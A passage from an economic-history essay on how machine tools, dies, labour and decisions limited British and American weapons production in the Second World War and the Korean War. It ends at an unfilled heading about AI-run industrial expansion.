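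Maintenance was more of a burden because mechanics had five ignition systems to look after. The first engines also had five water pumps, each with its own belt, and the belts often broke. Chrysler replaced them with a single gear-driven pump with five outlets. The five carburettors, which mix fuel and air, were at different heights and hard to synchronise, and some cylinders received more fuel than others. Chrysler eventually moved all five to the top of the engine.

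Pearce considers the engine very durable and reliable, and repeats a report that it could run with two of its five banks out of action. His main sources are histories of engines rather than army maintenance records, so he may overrate it. The early faults did not prevent large-scale use. *Weird Warrior*, from Mac's Motor City Garage, gives a total of 7,499 M4A4s built between July 1942 and November 1943. That is about 440 a month, most of the arsenal's output at the time.

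Chrysler's engineers avoided much of the tooling for a new tank engine and probably saved many months. They could do so because a complete, well-tested production line was about to become idle and because a tank can tolerate a heavy engine. The method would not have worked for the Spitfire, which could not have carried the weight.

### British tanks and their many makers

Early in the war, Britain made tanks mainly on standard machine tools and spread the work over existing firms rather than building a plant like the Detroit arsenal. Coombs counts 27 firms assembling the latest types in April 1941 and another 89 that were the main contractors for components. They included car makers, builders of locomotives and railway carriages, and heavy engineering firms.

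Many of these companies already had cranes and large machines for heavy work. A locomotive builder could bore and plane tank castings with some of its existing equipment, so Britain needed fewer new machines to start production than it did for aircraft engines. Dispersal also reduced the damage one air raid could do. But it meant that 27 firms had to assemble tanks from parts from all over the country, and each firm needed its own fixtures.

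British firms were also building five types at once. The Covenanter and Crusader were fast "cruiser" tanks, and the Matilda, Valentine and Churchill were slower, heavily armoured ones that supported infantry. The lorry maker Leyland Motors delivered 2,682 tanks across five different programmes between December 1940 and May 1945, about 50 a month. These included only 251 Covenanters and 654 Churchills. The Detroit arsenal could have built 2,682 tanks in five months at its average rate for 1943.

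As with aircraft, short runs made it harder to justify good tooling. After each change of type, Leyland also had to prepare new fixtures and teach its workers new tasks.

British designers used existing engines too, and in one case they joined two together.

| Tank | Weight (tons) | Engine | Horsepower per ton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matilda | 26.5 | Two AEC engines, 87 hp each | 6.6 |
| Churchill II | 39 | Bedford, 350 hp | 9.0 |
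| Crusader | 19 | Liberty, 340 hp | 17.9 |
| Centaur | 28 | Liberty, 395 hp | 14.1 |
| Cromwell III | 28 | Meteor, 600 hp | 21.4 |

The Matilda's engines came from a maker of buses and lorries. The Centaur and Cromwell, which followed the Crusader, were versions of one design. The Centaur had the Liberty, originally a First World War aircraft engine, and the Cromwell had the Meteor, which Rolls-Royce developed from the Merlin. The Meteor gave a tank of the same weight about 50 percent more power. British factories could build tanks without the Meteor, but those tanks were slower.

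### How far machine tools limited British output

Coombs mainly blames the priority given to aircraft and the army's urgent need for large numbers of tanks. In the summer of 1940 the army had just lost most of its tanks in France and expected an invasion. The government could not wait for thorough trials, so factories prepared to make some tanks before anyone had found all their faults. Coombs considers the resulting problems unavoidable.

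Machine tools were part of the priority problem. If an aircraft engine factory and a tank factory both wanted a gear-cutting machine, the tank factory went without because aircraft came first. More machines would have helped both factories, while a higher priority for tanks would have meant fewer engines for fighters or bombers.

The shortage of machine tools was probably most serious in 1940 and 1941, especially for gear-cutting and boring machines, since Britain depended heavily on America for both. Tank makers could make up for some of the missing machines by running old ones for longer or sending work to other firms, but both methods used skilled workers, who were also scarce.

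The argument that machine tools were the main limit is much weaker by 1942, because total deliveries had caught up with requirements. Reliability had become a serious concern, and an extra boring mill could help a factory make more tanks but could not correct a faulty design. In a 1,000-mile trial in July 1942, testers recorded how far each tank went before a defect stopped it or needed at least three hours of repair.

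Frequent reorganisation also made it hard to decide what to build. The Tank Board, which brought together soldiers, officials and industrialists, had four memberships between June 1940 and August 1942. Each lasted less than seven months and was followed by a gap of three to eleven weeks. The fifth served from September 1942 to April 1945.

Coombs is persuasive about the rush for numbers in 1940, but Britain may not have needed to keep so many tank types in production. Chrysler also built a flawed stopgap, but it prepared the tooling for one better design before switching to it. Britain had less time and faced air raids, and its tank makers lacked the kind of spare capacity Detroit had. Even so, with fewer types, firms could have shared fixtures, drawings and experience without needing more machine tools.

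Between September and December 1940 the British government also placed cash orders for 2,086 medium tanks in the United States, 1,686 of them Grants, the British version of the M3. Buying finished tanks saved British labour and factory space, but it did not avoid the shortage of machine tools altogether, because the American tank makers needed gear cutters and boring mills too, often from the same builders that were supplying British factories.

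## When tooling set the pace and when something else did

A new weapons factory in Britain or the United States usually took eight months to two years to finish its first product, and another 12 to 18 months to reach its planned rate. Shortages of machine tools, dies and jigs caused much of the delay in the first stage. Labour, design changes and management often mattered as much or more in the second stage. The shortage was narrower than the long waiting lists suggested, because both countries had plenty of some types of machine and could have run many of them for more hours.

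### The programmes compared

The months in this table run from the date a firm accepted the work, agreed on a site or signed a contract, so small differences mean little.

| Programme | Scarce equipment | Months to first unit | Months to planned rate | Main cause of delay | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merlin engine, Packard | Machine tools and gauges | 11 | 26 (forecast) | Late machine tools, changing drawings | Existing buildings |
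| Merlin engine, Ford in Manchester | Machine tools | 21 | About 38 | Equipping a new factory | Only three similar versions to make |
| B-24 bomber, Willow Run | Dies and assembly jigs | 19 | 37 | Tooling, then labour and design changes | Subcontracting, design changes in blocks |
| Spitfire, Castle Bromwich | Jigs and tools | 18 to 26 | Unknown | Tooling at first, later probably management | Experienced workers from Vickers |
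| M3 tank, Detroit | Probably large boring mills | 8 | About 20 (nearly reached) | Last machine tools to arrive | Outside suppliers |
| Torpedoes, Britain | Lathes, grinders and automatics | Already in production | At least 12 for each expansion | No serious delay | Early orders, existing factories |
| Oerlikon gun, Britain | American special-purpose machines | Already in production | Machines still missing after 21 | Competition for the same machines | A smaller programme |

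The first units are not strictly comparable. Chrysler's pilot tank and Packard's first engine came from plants far from ready for quantity production, whereas Ford's first Merlins from Manchester were deliveries. Regular tank production in Detroit began 11 months after the contract and three months after the pilot.

The time from the first unit to the planned rate varied less. It was about 12 months for tanks, 15 at Packard (on the army's forecast), 17 in Manchester and 18 at Willow Run. These factories made very different things and were short of different equipment, so the most likely common cause is the time needed to train thousands of people and correct the faults that appeared once production began. But four cases are too few to confirm this, and a factory also needed more machines and jigs to raise its rate.

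Castle Bromwich is the clearest case of a factory that stayed idle for reasons other than tooling, since it must have had most of its tools by the spring of 1940. The torpedo programme is a different kind of exception, because its planners ordered thousands of machines early enough that the long lead time did little harm.

These remedies all reduced the number of new machines that one programme needed. Willow Run and the Detroit arsenal sent work to firms that already had machines, more than half of the main torpedo schemes only added equipment at slow stages of production, and the Admiralty reduced its plans for the Oerlikon. Building machine tools faster helped every programme, but it took much longer.

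### Idle machines and inflated requirements

A manager had good reason to ask for more machines than he needed, because being one grinder short could stop his production line and an extra one cost his firm little if the government paid for it. He could also get more work from his existing machines by running them at night, but then he had to find a second crew.

American airframe plants left much of their capacity unused even at the height of the effort. In *Learning by Necessity*, Ilzetzki (2023) used manufacturers' monthly reports to the air force to compare the hours worked in each plant with the total if its Monday-morning crew had been on duty round the clock. The median plant peaked at 52 per cent of that total at the end of 1942, equivalent to a full crew working 87 hours a week, compared with about 35 per cent in peacetime.

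This is good evidence that most plants could have worked longer with more people. It is weaker evidence about machine tools, because the measure counts workers. A plant short of one type of milling machine might have run the few it had day and night while the rest of the building was nearly empty. Production workers were also already working long hours, averaging nearly 50 a week in the median plant in 1942.

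The sharpest dispute over requirements was in Britain, where in December 1941 the Ministry of Aircraft Production wanted 32,000 machine tools for its new bomber programme. Lord Beaverbrook, the Minister of Supply, told the Defence Committee that "no more machine tools are needed", apart from some special-purpose types and replacements. He argued that the aircraft factories had received over 30,000 that year and that some were still unused or even in their packing. His argument implied that at least half of the 32,000 were unnecessary.

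The Ministry of Aircraft Production replied that it had to base its needs on what factories could actually do. It assumed 165 per cent utilisation, which it thought was the only realistic figure for two-shift working. This presumably meant that the second shift did about 65 per cent as much work as the first.

By a rough calculation, the ministry would have needed slightly less than half of the 32,000 new machine tools it requested if every machine had worked two full shifts. Its programmes had received about 62,000 between the start of the war and the end of 1941, so the request would have brought the total to 94,000. Working at 165 per cent of a single shift, those could do as much as 155,000 machines on one shift. With two full shifts, 77,500 machines would be enough, and the ministry would need only about 15,500 new ones. Counting the machines that firms had owned before the war would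 reduce the number further.

Beaverbrook's estimate was therefore reasonable if factories could fill the second shift and any machine could do any job. But skilled workers were scarce, and about half of the ministry's requirement for 1942 was for engines, propellers and accessories, which needed types of machine that were hard to get. Some of the new machines were for new or modified designs, which longer hours on the old equipment could not always have produced.

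Beaverbrook was not neutral either. As Minister of Aircraft Production in 1940 he had made his own arrangements with the United States for machine tools, and he now ran a ministry that competed for them. Under the government's compromise, the Machine Tool Control would examine the aircraft ministry's requirements closely but was not to endanger the programme by limiting the supply of machines.

The Control found that some requests were inflated. In 1942 it refused requests for 8,000 machines, while the three supply ministries received more than 70,000. If refusals are any guide, requests were too high by perhaps a tenth, though firms may have exaggerated in ways the Control's engineers could not detect.

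### Walter Reuther's plan and the car factories

The American argument about idle machines began a year earlier. In December 1940 Walter Reuther, an official of the United Auto Workers union, proposed that the car industry use its spare capacity to build 500 fighters a day. He thought the industry could reach that rate within six months if the companies pooled their equipment and each plant made the parts that suited it best. The companies would postpone their next car models so that their toolmakers could make dies and fixtures for aircraft. A board representing government, management and labour would run the scheme.

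Car company executives replied that few of their machines were suitable for aircraft work, which needed greater accuracy, and that aircraft designs changed too often for their methods. They also did not want a union to share in running their plants. The government did not adopt the plan.

Reuther's target was far too high. At six days a week, 500 aircraft a day would be about 156,000 a year, but the entire American industry built about 96,000 in 1944, its best year. Many of those were large bombers, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to him, though the industry also had many new factories by then.

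His idea about toolmakers was better. In 1940 and 1941 they were still making dies for new cars while the aircraft programme was short of tooling. Ford's dies for the B-24 give a rough idea of what postponing new car models could have achieved. If they were equal to the dies for eight or nine model changes, skipping one change would have freed enough of Ford's toolmakers to make only about an eighth of the B-24 dies. Several companies together could have made a substantial start, but hardly in six months, because each tool had to be designed first.

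The conversion of car plants after February 1942 supported parts of both arguments, because the number of machines a company could reuse depended on the product. Chrysler could use about half of its assembly-line machine tools for the Bofors gun and far more of its engine equipment for the multibank tank engine, but Packard needed thousands of machines for the Merlin.

The executives were therefore largely right about the part of an aircraft that needed the most machine tools. They were too pessimistic about guns and tanks, and about the many simpler components in every weapon. Most American metalworking was also more adaptable than a car assembly line. Ristuccia and Tooze cite an estimate that outright mass production accounted for only 12.2 per cent of value added in American metalworking in 1923.

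The car makers' other resources were easier to convert than their machines. Ford's presses and die shops, Chrysler's suppliers and Packard's floor space all saved time. Reuther proposed to use these too, and the companies could have used more of them to make weapons during the 14 months between his proposal and the end of car production.

### How many machines the two sides had

The machine tool counts that Ristuccia and Tooze assembled for the United States and Germany give little support to the idea that machine tools in general limited production. If they had, a country with more of them should have been able to make more weapons.

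| Machines in metalworking | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 1,047,797 | 702,011 |
| 1938 (Germany), January 1940 (United States) | 940,829 | 989,852 |
| January 1945 | 1,517,518 | 1,565,394 |

The totals include presses, shears and welding equipment as well as metal-cutting machines. The American figures come from surveys by the magazine American Machinist, which scaled up firms' answers according to their number of employees. Germany's statistical office carried out a census in 1938, and the two historians relied on less detailed figures for the later war years. Small differences between the countries are therefore not important. The article also gives a lower American figure of 896,000 for the start of 1940.

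Germany had about as many machines as the United States at the start of the war and nearly half as many again per worker at the end. Yet American factories produced about 1.8 times as much per machine as German ones in 1929–30 and, calculated from the growth rates in the article, roughly 2.6 times as much by 1944. Much of the German equipment was new, although American investigators supposed after the war that German firms had simply hoarded old machines. German firms bought far more general-purpose lathes than American firms, which concentrated on fewer types. Bombing and the use of forced labour also reduced German factories' output.

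American output also rose faster than the stock of machines could have. Metalworking production was 2.3 times as high in 1941 as in 1939. Doubling the stock of machines in those two years would have required over 900,000 new ones, more than American builders made during the whole war. Firms must have brought idle machines back into use and run busy ones for longer, which they had plenty of room to do after the depression of the 1930s.

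Ristuccia and Tooze estimated how much machines contributed over a longer period. Between 1929 and 1944 American metalworking output grew by 282 per cent, the number of workers by 133 per cent and the number of machines by 36 per cent, counting only types that they could follow throughout. A common method in economics, growth accounting, gives labour a weight of 0.7 and capital a weight of 0.3:

282 = (0.7 × 133) + (0.3 × 36) + remainder

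Labour then accounts for 93 percentage points of the growth and machines for 11, or 4 per cent of the total. The remaining 178 points, or 63 per cent, cover everything that a count of workers and machines leaves out, including second shifts, longer working weeks, better machines and better methods. The small share for machines therefore does not show that machine tools hardly mattered.

The calculation also treats all machines as interchangeable, which they were not. The total American stock grew 1.6-fold between 1940 and 1945, but the stock of some types grew much faster.

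| Type | Growth, 1940 to 1945 | Number in 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Thread grinders | 7.8-fold | 5,941 |
| Honing and lapping machines, which finish surfaces very smoothly | 6.7-fold | 16,134 |
| Gear shapers | 6.7-fold | 12,367 |
| Precision boring machines | 6.3-fold | 15,636 |
| Centreless grinders | 4.8-fold | 14,769 |

Ristuccia and Tooze call these "bottleneck tools" and list ten types, two of which are welding equipment. The other eight came to about 113,000 machines in 1945, or 7 per cent of the stock. Many of them did the accurate work that engines needed on gears, threads and cylinders. A shortage of a few thousand machines of the right types could prevent a country from expanding engine production, even if it owned a million machines in total.

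Fast growth in a type of machine tool does not prove that a shortage of that type held up production, since it also means that builders managed to supply it. But the list fits the complaints of the time, such as the British shortages of centreless grinders for fuzes and thread grinders for taps. The evidence that particular types limited production is therefore much stronger than the evidence that machine tools as a whole did.

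### Raising output without more machines

If a plant has no spare capacity, extra orders should make its customers wait. Ilzetzki tested whether American aircraft plants instead found ways to produce more. His data cover 204 combinations of plant and model, from 61 plants and 83 aircraft models, and include the labour used per aircraft each month for each combination.

Plants that received large orders became more productive, but a simple comparison would have been misleading because the government probably gave them the orders because they were already doing well. Ilzetzki found that their productivity was already higher in the months before the extra production.

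Ilzetzki avoided this problem by using demand for broad types of aircraft, such as bombers, fighters, transports and trainers. If the air force needed more transports for a new campaign, every plant that made transports was likely to receive more orders, whether it was efficient or not. He predicted each plant's production of a model from the output of all the other plants making the same type. This works only if military needs, rather than expected gains in efficiency, decided how many aircraft of each type the country bought. Reports by wartime agencies suggest that military needs largely did.

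A 1 per cent increase in demand raised output per hour of work by about a third of a per cent within a year. If the same relationship held for larger changes, a plant with 30 per cent more orders would become about 10 per cent more productive, so it would need about 18 per cent more hours of work instead of 30. Productivity rose by a similar amount when Ilzetzki allowed for each plant's factory space and how intensively the plant worked.

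Plants that used more of their capacity than the median early in the war gained about 60 per cent more in output per hour than the others did from the same increase in demand. When Ilzetzki also allowed for factory space, their gain was about double that of the others. He calls this "learning by necessity". Managers who could add few extra hours had a stronger reason to adopt production-line methods, send work to other firms and reduce absenteeism.

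It is less certain that pressure on capacity caused the difference. The busy plants were older on average and may have had more experienced managers. In the online appendix to the published version of *Learning by Necessity* (2024), Ilzetzki found a similar pattern after allowing for age, but his method for predicting demand was statistically weak in that test. Plants that started with spare capacity also improved at least as much over the war as a whole as the busy ones, which stood out only in how they responded to additional demand.

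The study's findings apply to plants that were already building aircraft, so they do not show how long a new factory waited for its first dies or milling machines. Ilzetzki had no count of each plant's machines and measured its capital mainly by floor space. He found that floor space came into use about nine months after the spending on it, which meant a plant could not quickly end a shortage by expanding.

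Within those limits, his results count against a strict version of the claim that tooling set the pace, because a plant's equipment did not fix its output once it was running. After January 1942, factory space and hours of work in the aircraft industry both grew about 2.5-fold while the number of aircraft built grew 3.5-fold, so the industry made about 40 per cent more aircraft for the same space and labour. Part of this gain probably came from better use of the jigs and machines that the plants had waited for in 1941 and 1942.

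### From machine tools to metals and labour

Machine tools were most often the tightest limit on production in 1940 and 1941. At the end of 1940, British army production programmes were about 15,000 machine tools short of their requirements. In August 1941, about 7,000 machine tools for aircraft production were overdue, and the aircraft ministry's supply board had concluded that the shortage was holding back many of its schemes.

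Late in 1942 the Admiralty began to re-equip British shipyards, and it had much less trouble than with the Oerlikon. It needed 1,170 machine tools, most of them standard British types. Within a few weeks it had been promised nearly 500, and 580 had arrived by May 1943, about six months after the start. Large boring machines, presses and other heavy equipment were still hard to find. The backlog for army production fell to about 7,000 at the end of 1942 and 500 at the end of 1944.

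As factories got more machines, they could use more metal, and metal became scarce. In November 1942 the War Production Board announced a system for dividing steel, copper and aluminium among American programmes, because there was not enough for all the weapons that the new factories could make. Sometimes metal was short because the machines needed to process it were short. Britain spent £17 million on plant for turning light alloys into sheets, extrusions, castings and forgings, more than half of it for the heavy bomber programme. The rolling mills and presses were so hard to obtain that the government put the Machine Tool Control in charge of them, although they were not normally classed as machine tools.

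Officials had worried about labour from the start. A December 1940 forecast in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Speeches; Aircraft Production* (1940) estimated that American manufacturers of airframes, engines and propellers would have to expand from 205,600 workers in October 1940 to 455,500 by August 1941, adding 25,000 a month. The manufacturers also planned to increase their floor space 2.4-fold, so in 1940 the industry was short of both workers and plant.

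In 1940 millions of Americans still needed jobs, and a new recruit could learn a narrow task much faster than a tool builder could deliver a special-purpose machine. By 1943 unemployment had almost disappeared and the armed forces had taken many of the men. Most aircraft plants were in areas that the War Manpower Commission, which directed civilian labour, considered particularly short of workers. Labour was also often the most serious shortage in Britain by then, though Mensforth thought that British airframe factories had run short of labour before materials.

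The order of the shortages therefore differed between countries and industries, and the shortages overlapped. Lack of labour helped keep up the demand for machine tools. In 1943 the Ministry of Aircraft Production still wanted about 24,600 machines, partly for new designs and partly because some of them would let a factory make more propellers, undercarriages or engines with the workers it had.

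## How much of the lead time was thinking and how much was making

Before toolmakers cut metal for a new weapon, officials had to choose the weapon, planners had to decide how to make each part, and draughtsmen had to design the tools. This was thinking time. Making time was the physical work that followed, plus the wait for a machine tool builder to start on an order. Thinking probably took about a third of the lead time at a factory waiting for machine tools, and about two thirds at one waiting for dies and jigs. These shares are estimates, because the figures from the period divide the work differently.

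### The stages and how long they took

The most detailed timetable, for a typical jet fighter, appeared in late 1951 in a newsletter of the Aircraft Industries Association, the American manufacturers' trade body. *New Fighters For Late 1950's Must Be Designed Now* allowed 48 months from the military's first request to the first production aircraft. The military took three months to decide on each of three contract awards. Studying methods and writing operation sheets, which set out how to make each part, took 22½ months. Working out which machine tools to buy took six months, and buying them took eight.

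The durations in the timetable add up to more than 200 months, but the stages overlapped a great deal. A wartime aircraft also needed less planning than one built ten years later. AIA put the engineering work for an initial order of fighters at 414 hours per aircraft in 1941–42, and at more than 3,300 hours a decade later. Smaller orders may explain part of the increase, since they spread the same design work over fewer aircraft.

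Engineers were scarce during the war too. British aircraft firms generally had 100 to 130 draughtsmen, and a new fighter took 100,000 to 200,000 hours of engineering work. Mensforth thought that larger design staffs would have shortened development substantially, and that about 25 per cent more people would have been enough. The reported size of Ford's tool-design group for the B-24 implies about 60 hours of design work for each die or fixture, if everyone worked 50 hours a week for a year.

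The wait for a machine tool had two parts, the builder's queue and the time to build the machine. The queue, measured as unfilled orders divided by monthly output, was about a year long at the end of 1940. In December 1942 the War Production Board reported more than $1 billion of unfilled orders, or nine months' work, according to Press Association's *Machine Tools* (1942). Depending on priority, a buyer could wait less than this or much longer.

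Building a machine tool took six to twelve months, according to the Senate Select Committee on Small Business, which investigated a new shortage during the Korean War. Its figures for Bullard, a Connecticut maker of vertical turret lathes, help separate building time from waiting time. In March 1952 Bullard had only seven of its largest lathes on order and expected to finish them in nine months. It had 133 orders for a smaller automatic model and expected those to take 21 months. With so few of the largest lathes to make, Bullard probably needed close to nine months to build one. Most of the extra year for the smaller model was probably time spent waiting behind other orders.

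Japan is a useful check because its machine tool industry was in a slump and had hardly any orders. American experts who visited in early 1952 thought it could deliver almost any type of machine tool within three months to a year.

Builders spent some of this time on castings. Iron cools unevenly in the mould, which leaves stresses that can warp a machine bed after it is machined flat. Builders had traditionally left large castings to season for months, but heating them in a furnace could relieve the stresses in days. Seasoning therefore need not have added much to wartime lead times, though practice probably varied.

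Trial and correction took two or three months in the better-documented cases. Chrysler needed three months to go from a pilot tank to regular production, and Packard's first Merlin completed a 50-hour test about ten weeks after it first ran. Rework after design changes is harder to time because it happened alongside other work.

The table divides up an 18-month lead time at two imaginary factories. All the figures are rough estimates and include only work that delayed the first product.

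| Stage | Engine factory waiting for machine tools (months) | Airframe factory waiting for dies and jigs (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what to build | 2 | 2 |
| Process planning | 3 | 3 |
| Tool design | 0 | 6 |
| Tool builder's queue | 6 | 0 |
| Casting and machining | 4 | 4 |
| Hand fitting | 1 | 1 |
| Trial and correction | 1 | 1 |
| Rework after design changes | 1 | 1 |

The engine factory's draughtsmen can design its tools while the machine tools are on order. The airframe factory's presses arrive before its dies are ready, so the queue for presses adds nothing to the lead time. If half the time spent on correction and rework is thinking, the engine factory spends six of its 18 months on thinking and the airframe factory spends 12.

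### What faster thinking could save

The critical path is the longest chain of steps in which each must wait for the one before. Suppose the lead time is T, thinking takes a share c of the critical path, and people or machines learn to do that thinking s times faster. The making time stays the same, so the new lead time is

T[(1 − c) + c/s]

However large s becomes, the lead time cannot fall below T(1 − c). Computer engineers call this formula Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much faster a program runs when only part of it is sped up.

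| Speed of thinking | Engine factory, c = 1/3 (months) | Airframe factory, c = 2/3 (months) |
|---|---|---|
| As before | 18 | 18 |
| 2 times faster | 15 | 12 |
| 10 times faster | 12.6 | 7.2 |
| 100 times faster | 12.1 | 6.1 |
| Instant | 12 | 6 |

The first increases in thinking speed save the most time. At the engine factory, thinking ten times faster saves 5.4 months, while thinking a hundred times faster saves only about two weeks more.

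Thinking adds to the lead time only when it is on the critical path. If the engine factory's draughtsmen take six months to design its fixtures while the machine tools are on order for ten months, designing the fixtures in a day would not bring production forward, because they would sit in a store until the machines arrived.

The formula can also overstate the saving, because a different chain of work may become the longest. Suppose the airframe factory orders its presses after five months of deciding and planning, and they take nine months to arrive. (Some British extrusion presses went from order to full operation in nine months during the war.) With two more months for correction and rework, this chain takes 16 months, so it does not delay a factory that needs 18 months for its dies. If thinking becomes ten times faster, the dies need only 7.2 months, but the presses still take nine months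 to arrive and their whole chain takes 10.6 months. The factory now has to wait for the presses, so it saves 7.4 months instead of the 10.8 in the table.

Redesigning parts sometimes took longer than building new plant. Mensforth writes that some British aircraft designers expected forgings to be scarce at the end of 1941, so they designed more parts as high-strength castings. By the time these designs affected production, the forging industry had expanded enough to meet demand, while the casting industry was overloaded. He concludes that Britain could usually raise the output of a material faster than designers could change to another one.

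### Decisions that reduced the physical work

The formula treats making time as fixed, but the designers' mistake over castings suggests that better decisions can reduce the amount of making or let it start sooner. Chrysler, for example, avoided much of the tooling for a new tank engine by joining five car engines together.

The best account of how planning could cause tooling shortages is Sohler's *Operating Control Techniques* (1946), which describes methods at North American Aviation's California plant. The plant often ran short of tooling in the last 30 to 60 days before it completed the first aircraft of a new contract. Its planners found that they were causing the shortage by scheduling each tool to be ready just before the factory needed it. This left too much of the work for the last few weeks, when the toolmakers were already working 50 to 60 hours a week.

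Suppose a set of tools needs 20,000 hours of work and the toolroom has 1,000 hours a week to spare, enough to finish in 20 weeks. If it spends only 500 hours a week on the job for the first twelve weeks, the remaining 14,000 hours will take another 14 weeks. The first aircraft will be six weeks late, although the toolroom had enough capacity to finish on time. To prevent this, North American set a weekly total of tooling hours from the start and let the toolmakers work on whichever drawings had arrived.

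In 1944 the army wanted more P-51 fighters, which the same plant was making at ten a day. Workers were so scarce that the plant could make more only by ending B-25 bomber production, and its planners set a maximum of 20 P-51s a day based on the workforce they expected. At the current speed of work, that rate would have required duplicates of many large jigs. But labour per aircraft was falling, so the planners estimated how long each assembly job would take at peak output and found "a surprisingly large number" of the duplicates unnecessary. They also cut the time for converting the bomber line from three weeks to ten days by having workers prepare the new conveyor equipment in advance and install it station by station behind the last bomber. Sohler was describing his own company's success, but his explanation of why the shortages occurred is convincing.

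Better information could shorten queues as well. When war broke out, suppliers of light alloys were quoting British aircraft firms delivery times of nine or ten months or more. Buyers responded by ordering more than they needed, which added metal that nobody was going to use to the suppliers' order books. The government then matched each firm's orders to its aircraft programme, with agreed allowances for scrap and spares.

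If better decisions remove a share r of the making time, the lead time becomes T[(1 − c)(1 − r) + c/s]. At the engine factory, thinking ten times faster reduces the lead time to 12.6 months. If better decisions also remove a quarter of the making time, it falls to 9.6 months. Without that reduction in making time, even instant thinking would only reduce the lead time to 12 months.

How large r could be depends on the remedy. Ordering earlier can take months of waiting off the critical path, but only if someone knows early enough what the factory will need. Fewer errors and simpler designs leave less work for everyone. Better allocation can get a machine to one factory sooner, but another factory then waits longer, so the country gains only if the first factory's product is more urgent.

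### Where skilled fitting belongs

Hand fitting is hard to classify as thinking or making because the fitter does both at once. To make a slide on a machine tool run true, he coats a flat reference plate with dye and rubs the slide against it. The dye marks the high spots, and he scrapes a little metal off each. He repeats this until the marks are spread evenly. Deciding where to scrape and how hard to press takes judgement that few fitters could write down, but removing the metal takes time however well the fitter understands the job.

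For a single order, fitting counts as making, because faster planning in the office will not speed up fitters who already know their work. Over several years, a shortage of fitters is more like a shortage of knowledge, because the firm has to teach the skill to new people.

Teaching the skill was slow and took time from people who already had it. The Cleveland builder Warner & Swasey had 600 production workers in June 1950 and hired nearly 1,000 people in the next six months. Its overall efficiency fell by about 37 percent. If all the recruits were production workers and stayed, the firm had 2.7 times as many production workers but only about 1.7 times as much output. Its manufacturing head told the Senate committee that 600 workers were too few to train so many.

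A firm could also reduce the need for hand skill. In Japan, the American visitors saw a great deal of hand scraping and fitting to make up for inaccurate machining. Much of the country's factory equipment predated the war. Better machine tools would have removed some of this work, but they would have had to be built first.

The making of master shapes for jet engine blades changed more quickly. Producing one had taken nearly six months and cost more than $4,000. By 1951 an engine company had linked an electronic eye to a jig borer, so that the machine followed a drawing of the blade's outline. According to AIA, making a master this way took three working days and cost about $100. AIA is a trade association describing its own industry's progress, so the comparison may be flattering. Even so, engineers had clearly transferred much of the skill to a machine. The saving would shorten an engine's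 total lead time only to the extent that other work had been waiting for the masters.

### The Korean War shortage

When the Korean War began in June 1950, the United States had to expand arms production again. American officials and manufacturers now knew how to use pool orders, priorities, tax relief and subcontracting. The government also had 75 aircraft plants in reserve, a large stockpile of machine tools and contracts already prepared, according to *The Jetmakers*, a history of the aircraft industry. Yet by July 1951 machine tool builders had 23 months of unfilled orders, almost twice the backlog at the end of 1940.

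*The Jetmakers* argues that the plans were nearly useless because they assumed a total war, but the government wanted a limited expansion. The stockpile was more useful. The engine maker Pratt & Whitney got about half of its government machine tools from reserves, so it didn't have to queue for those tools or wait for them to be built. New machines took one to three years to arrive, and most special-purpose ones took more than two.

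The builders faced serious physical problems. They were still weak from the slump that followed the sale of surplus machines after 1945. Bullard was making only about 15 machines a month in June 1950, compared with 300 at its wartime peak, and its main lathe had grown from about 300 parts to 850. The new jet engines also needed machine tools that did not exist. Time reported in 1951 that Cincinnati Milling Machine, the largest American builder, had to invent a machine to make a new landing gear, working from an aircraft company's description of the gear. Such machines took "months to design, months more to make". Some machines were complete except for an electric starter and could not leave the builders' shops without it.

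Government decisions made the shortage worse. Builders came to Washington for help in September 1950, but most of the important measures took another year or more.

| Measure | Date | Months after the war began |
|---|---|---|
| Price freeze that held many machine tools at pre-war prices | January 1951 | 7 |
| Relief from the freeze | August 1951 | 14 |
| Top priority for builders' own machine tools | August 1951 | 14 |
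| Special priority for builders' materials | December 1951 | 17 |
| List of the most urgent military programmes | January 1952 | 18 |
| Numbered list to settle the order of deliveries | April 1952 | 22 |

The price freeze discouraged expansion because a machine could take a year to build, and wages and material prices rose in the meantime. Without a list of urgent programmes, officials could not tell a builder which customer to serve first. Even the January list gave little guidance, because it put 15 programmes in a top group without ranking them, then gave the air force, navy and army alternate places among about 275 others. Two officials testified that the services had tossed a coin to decide who went first, though the chairman of the Munitions Board denied it.

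In January 1951 the air force began negotiating a contract for Fisher Body, a division of General Motors, to build 757 of Bullard's lathes. The contract was not settled until September, mainly because the parties could not agree a price under the government's rules. By February 1952 Fisher was within a few weeks of delivering its first lathe. Negotiation had taken eight months and preparing to build about five, though Fisher may have started preparing before September.

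The government then cancelled the contract because the air force no longer needed the lathes. It had cut its aircraft programme, and contractors had found other machines to do the work. Each lathe would have cost about $90,600, compared with $38,000 for one from Bullard's own factory. An earlier contract would have produced lathes sooner, but better forecasting might have avoided the order.

Clay Bedford, an adviser to the Secretary of Defense, attributed more of the delay to engineering that nobody had done in peacetime. The military had neglected process engineering between 1946 and 1948, so engineers were now planning production while factories were trying to start it. They ordered machine tools late, so the tools arrived late. This thinking held up production, and engineers could have done most of it before the war without building a single machine.

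The experience of Buick, a General Motors division, shows how far ingenuity could reduce a shortage of machine tools once it had begun. Buick's first production line for a new jet engine needed 1,984 machine tools, and in March 1952 it was still waiting for 1,477. By improvising and using its own toolroom, Buick thought it could cut that shortage by more than 90 per cent, to 125 tools, but the promised delivery dates for those ran into 1954.

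The industry's deliveries give a rough measure of how long the government's delay held up output. They rose from about $25 million in July 1950 to $48 million in July 1951 and $86 million in January 1952. Output was doubling about every 13 months in the first period and about every seven in the second. At the faster rate throughout, deliveries would have reached $86 million in just under 13 months instead of 18, which suggests that late decisions delayed output by about five months. The true delay to output was probably shorter, because the later growth depended on people whom builders had hired and trained in the first year, and because some of the rise may reflect higher prices. But the estimate leaves out the harm done by sending machines to the wrong customers.

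The Senate committee concluded that the shortage was avoidable and blamed "gross mismanagement". It had good evidence of late decisions, but much of its information about the builders' difficulties came from the builders themselves, who had an interest in blaming Washington. Swan Bergstrom, the official who gave the committee many of the production figures, was a vice-president of Cincinnati Milling Machine.

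The government could have avoided the shortage entirely only by acting years earlier, keeping more of its surplus machines and supporting the builders through the slump. Once the war had begun, prompt decisions could have shortened the wait but not replaced the lost workers and capacity at once. By May 1952 the builders had price relief, materials and a ranked list of customers, and they were delivering more than they received in new orders, but they still had 13½ months of work on their books.

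## Whether an AI-run expansion would meet the same limit

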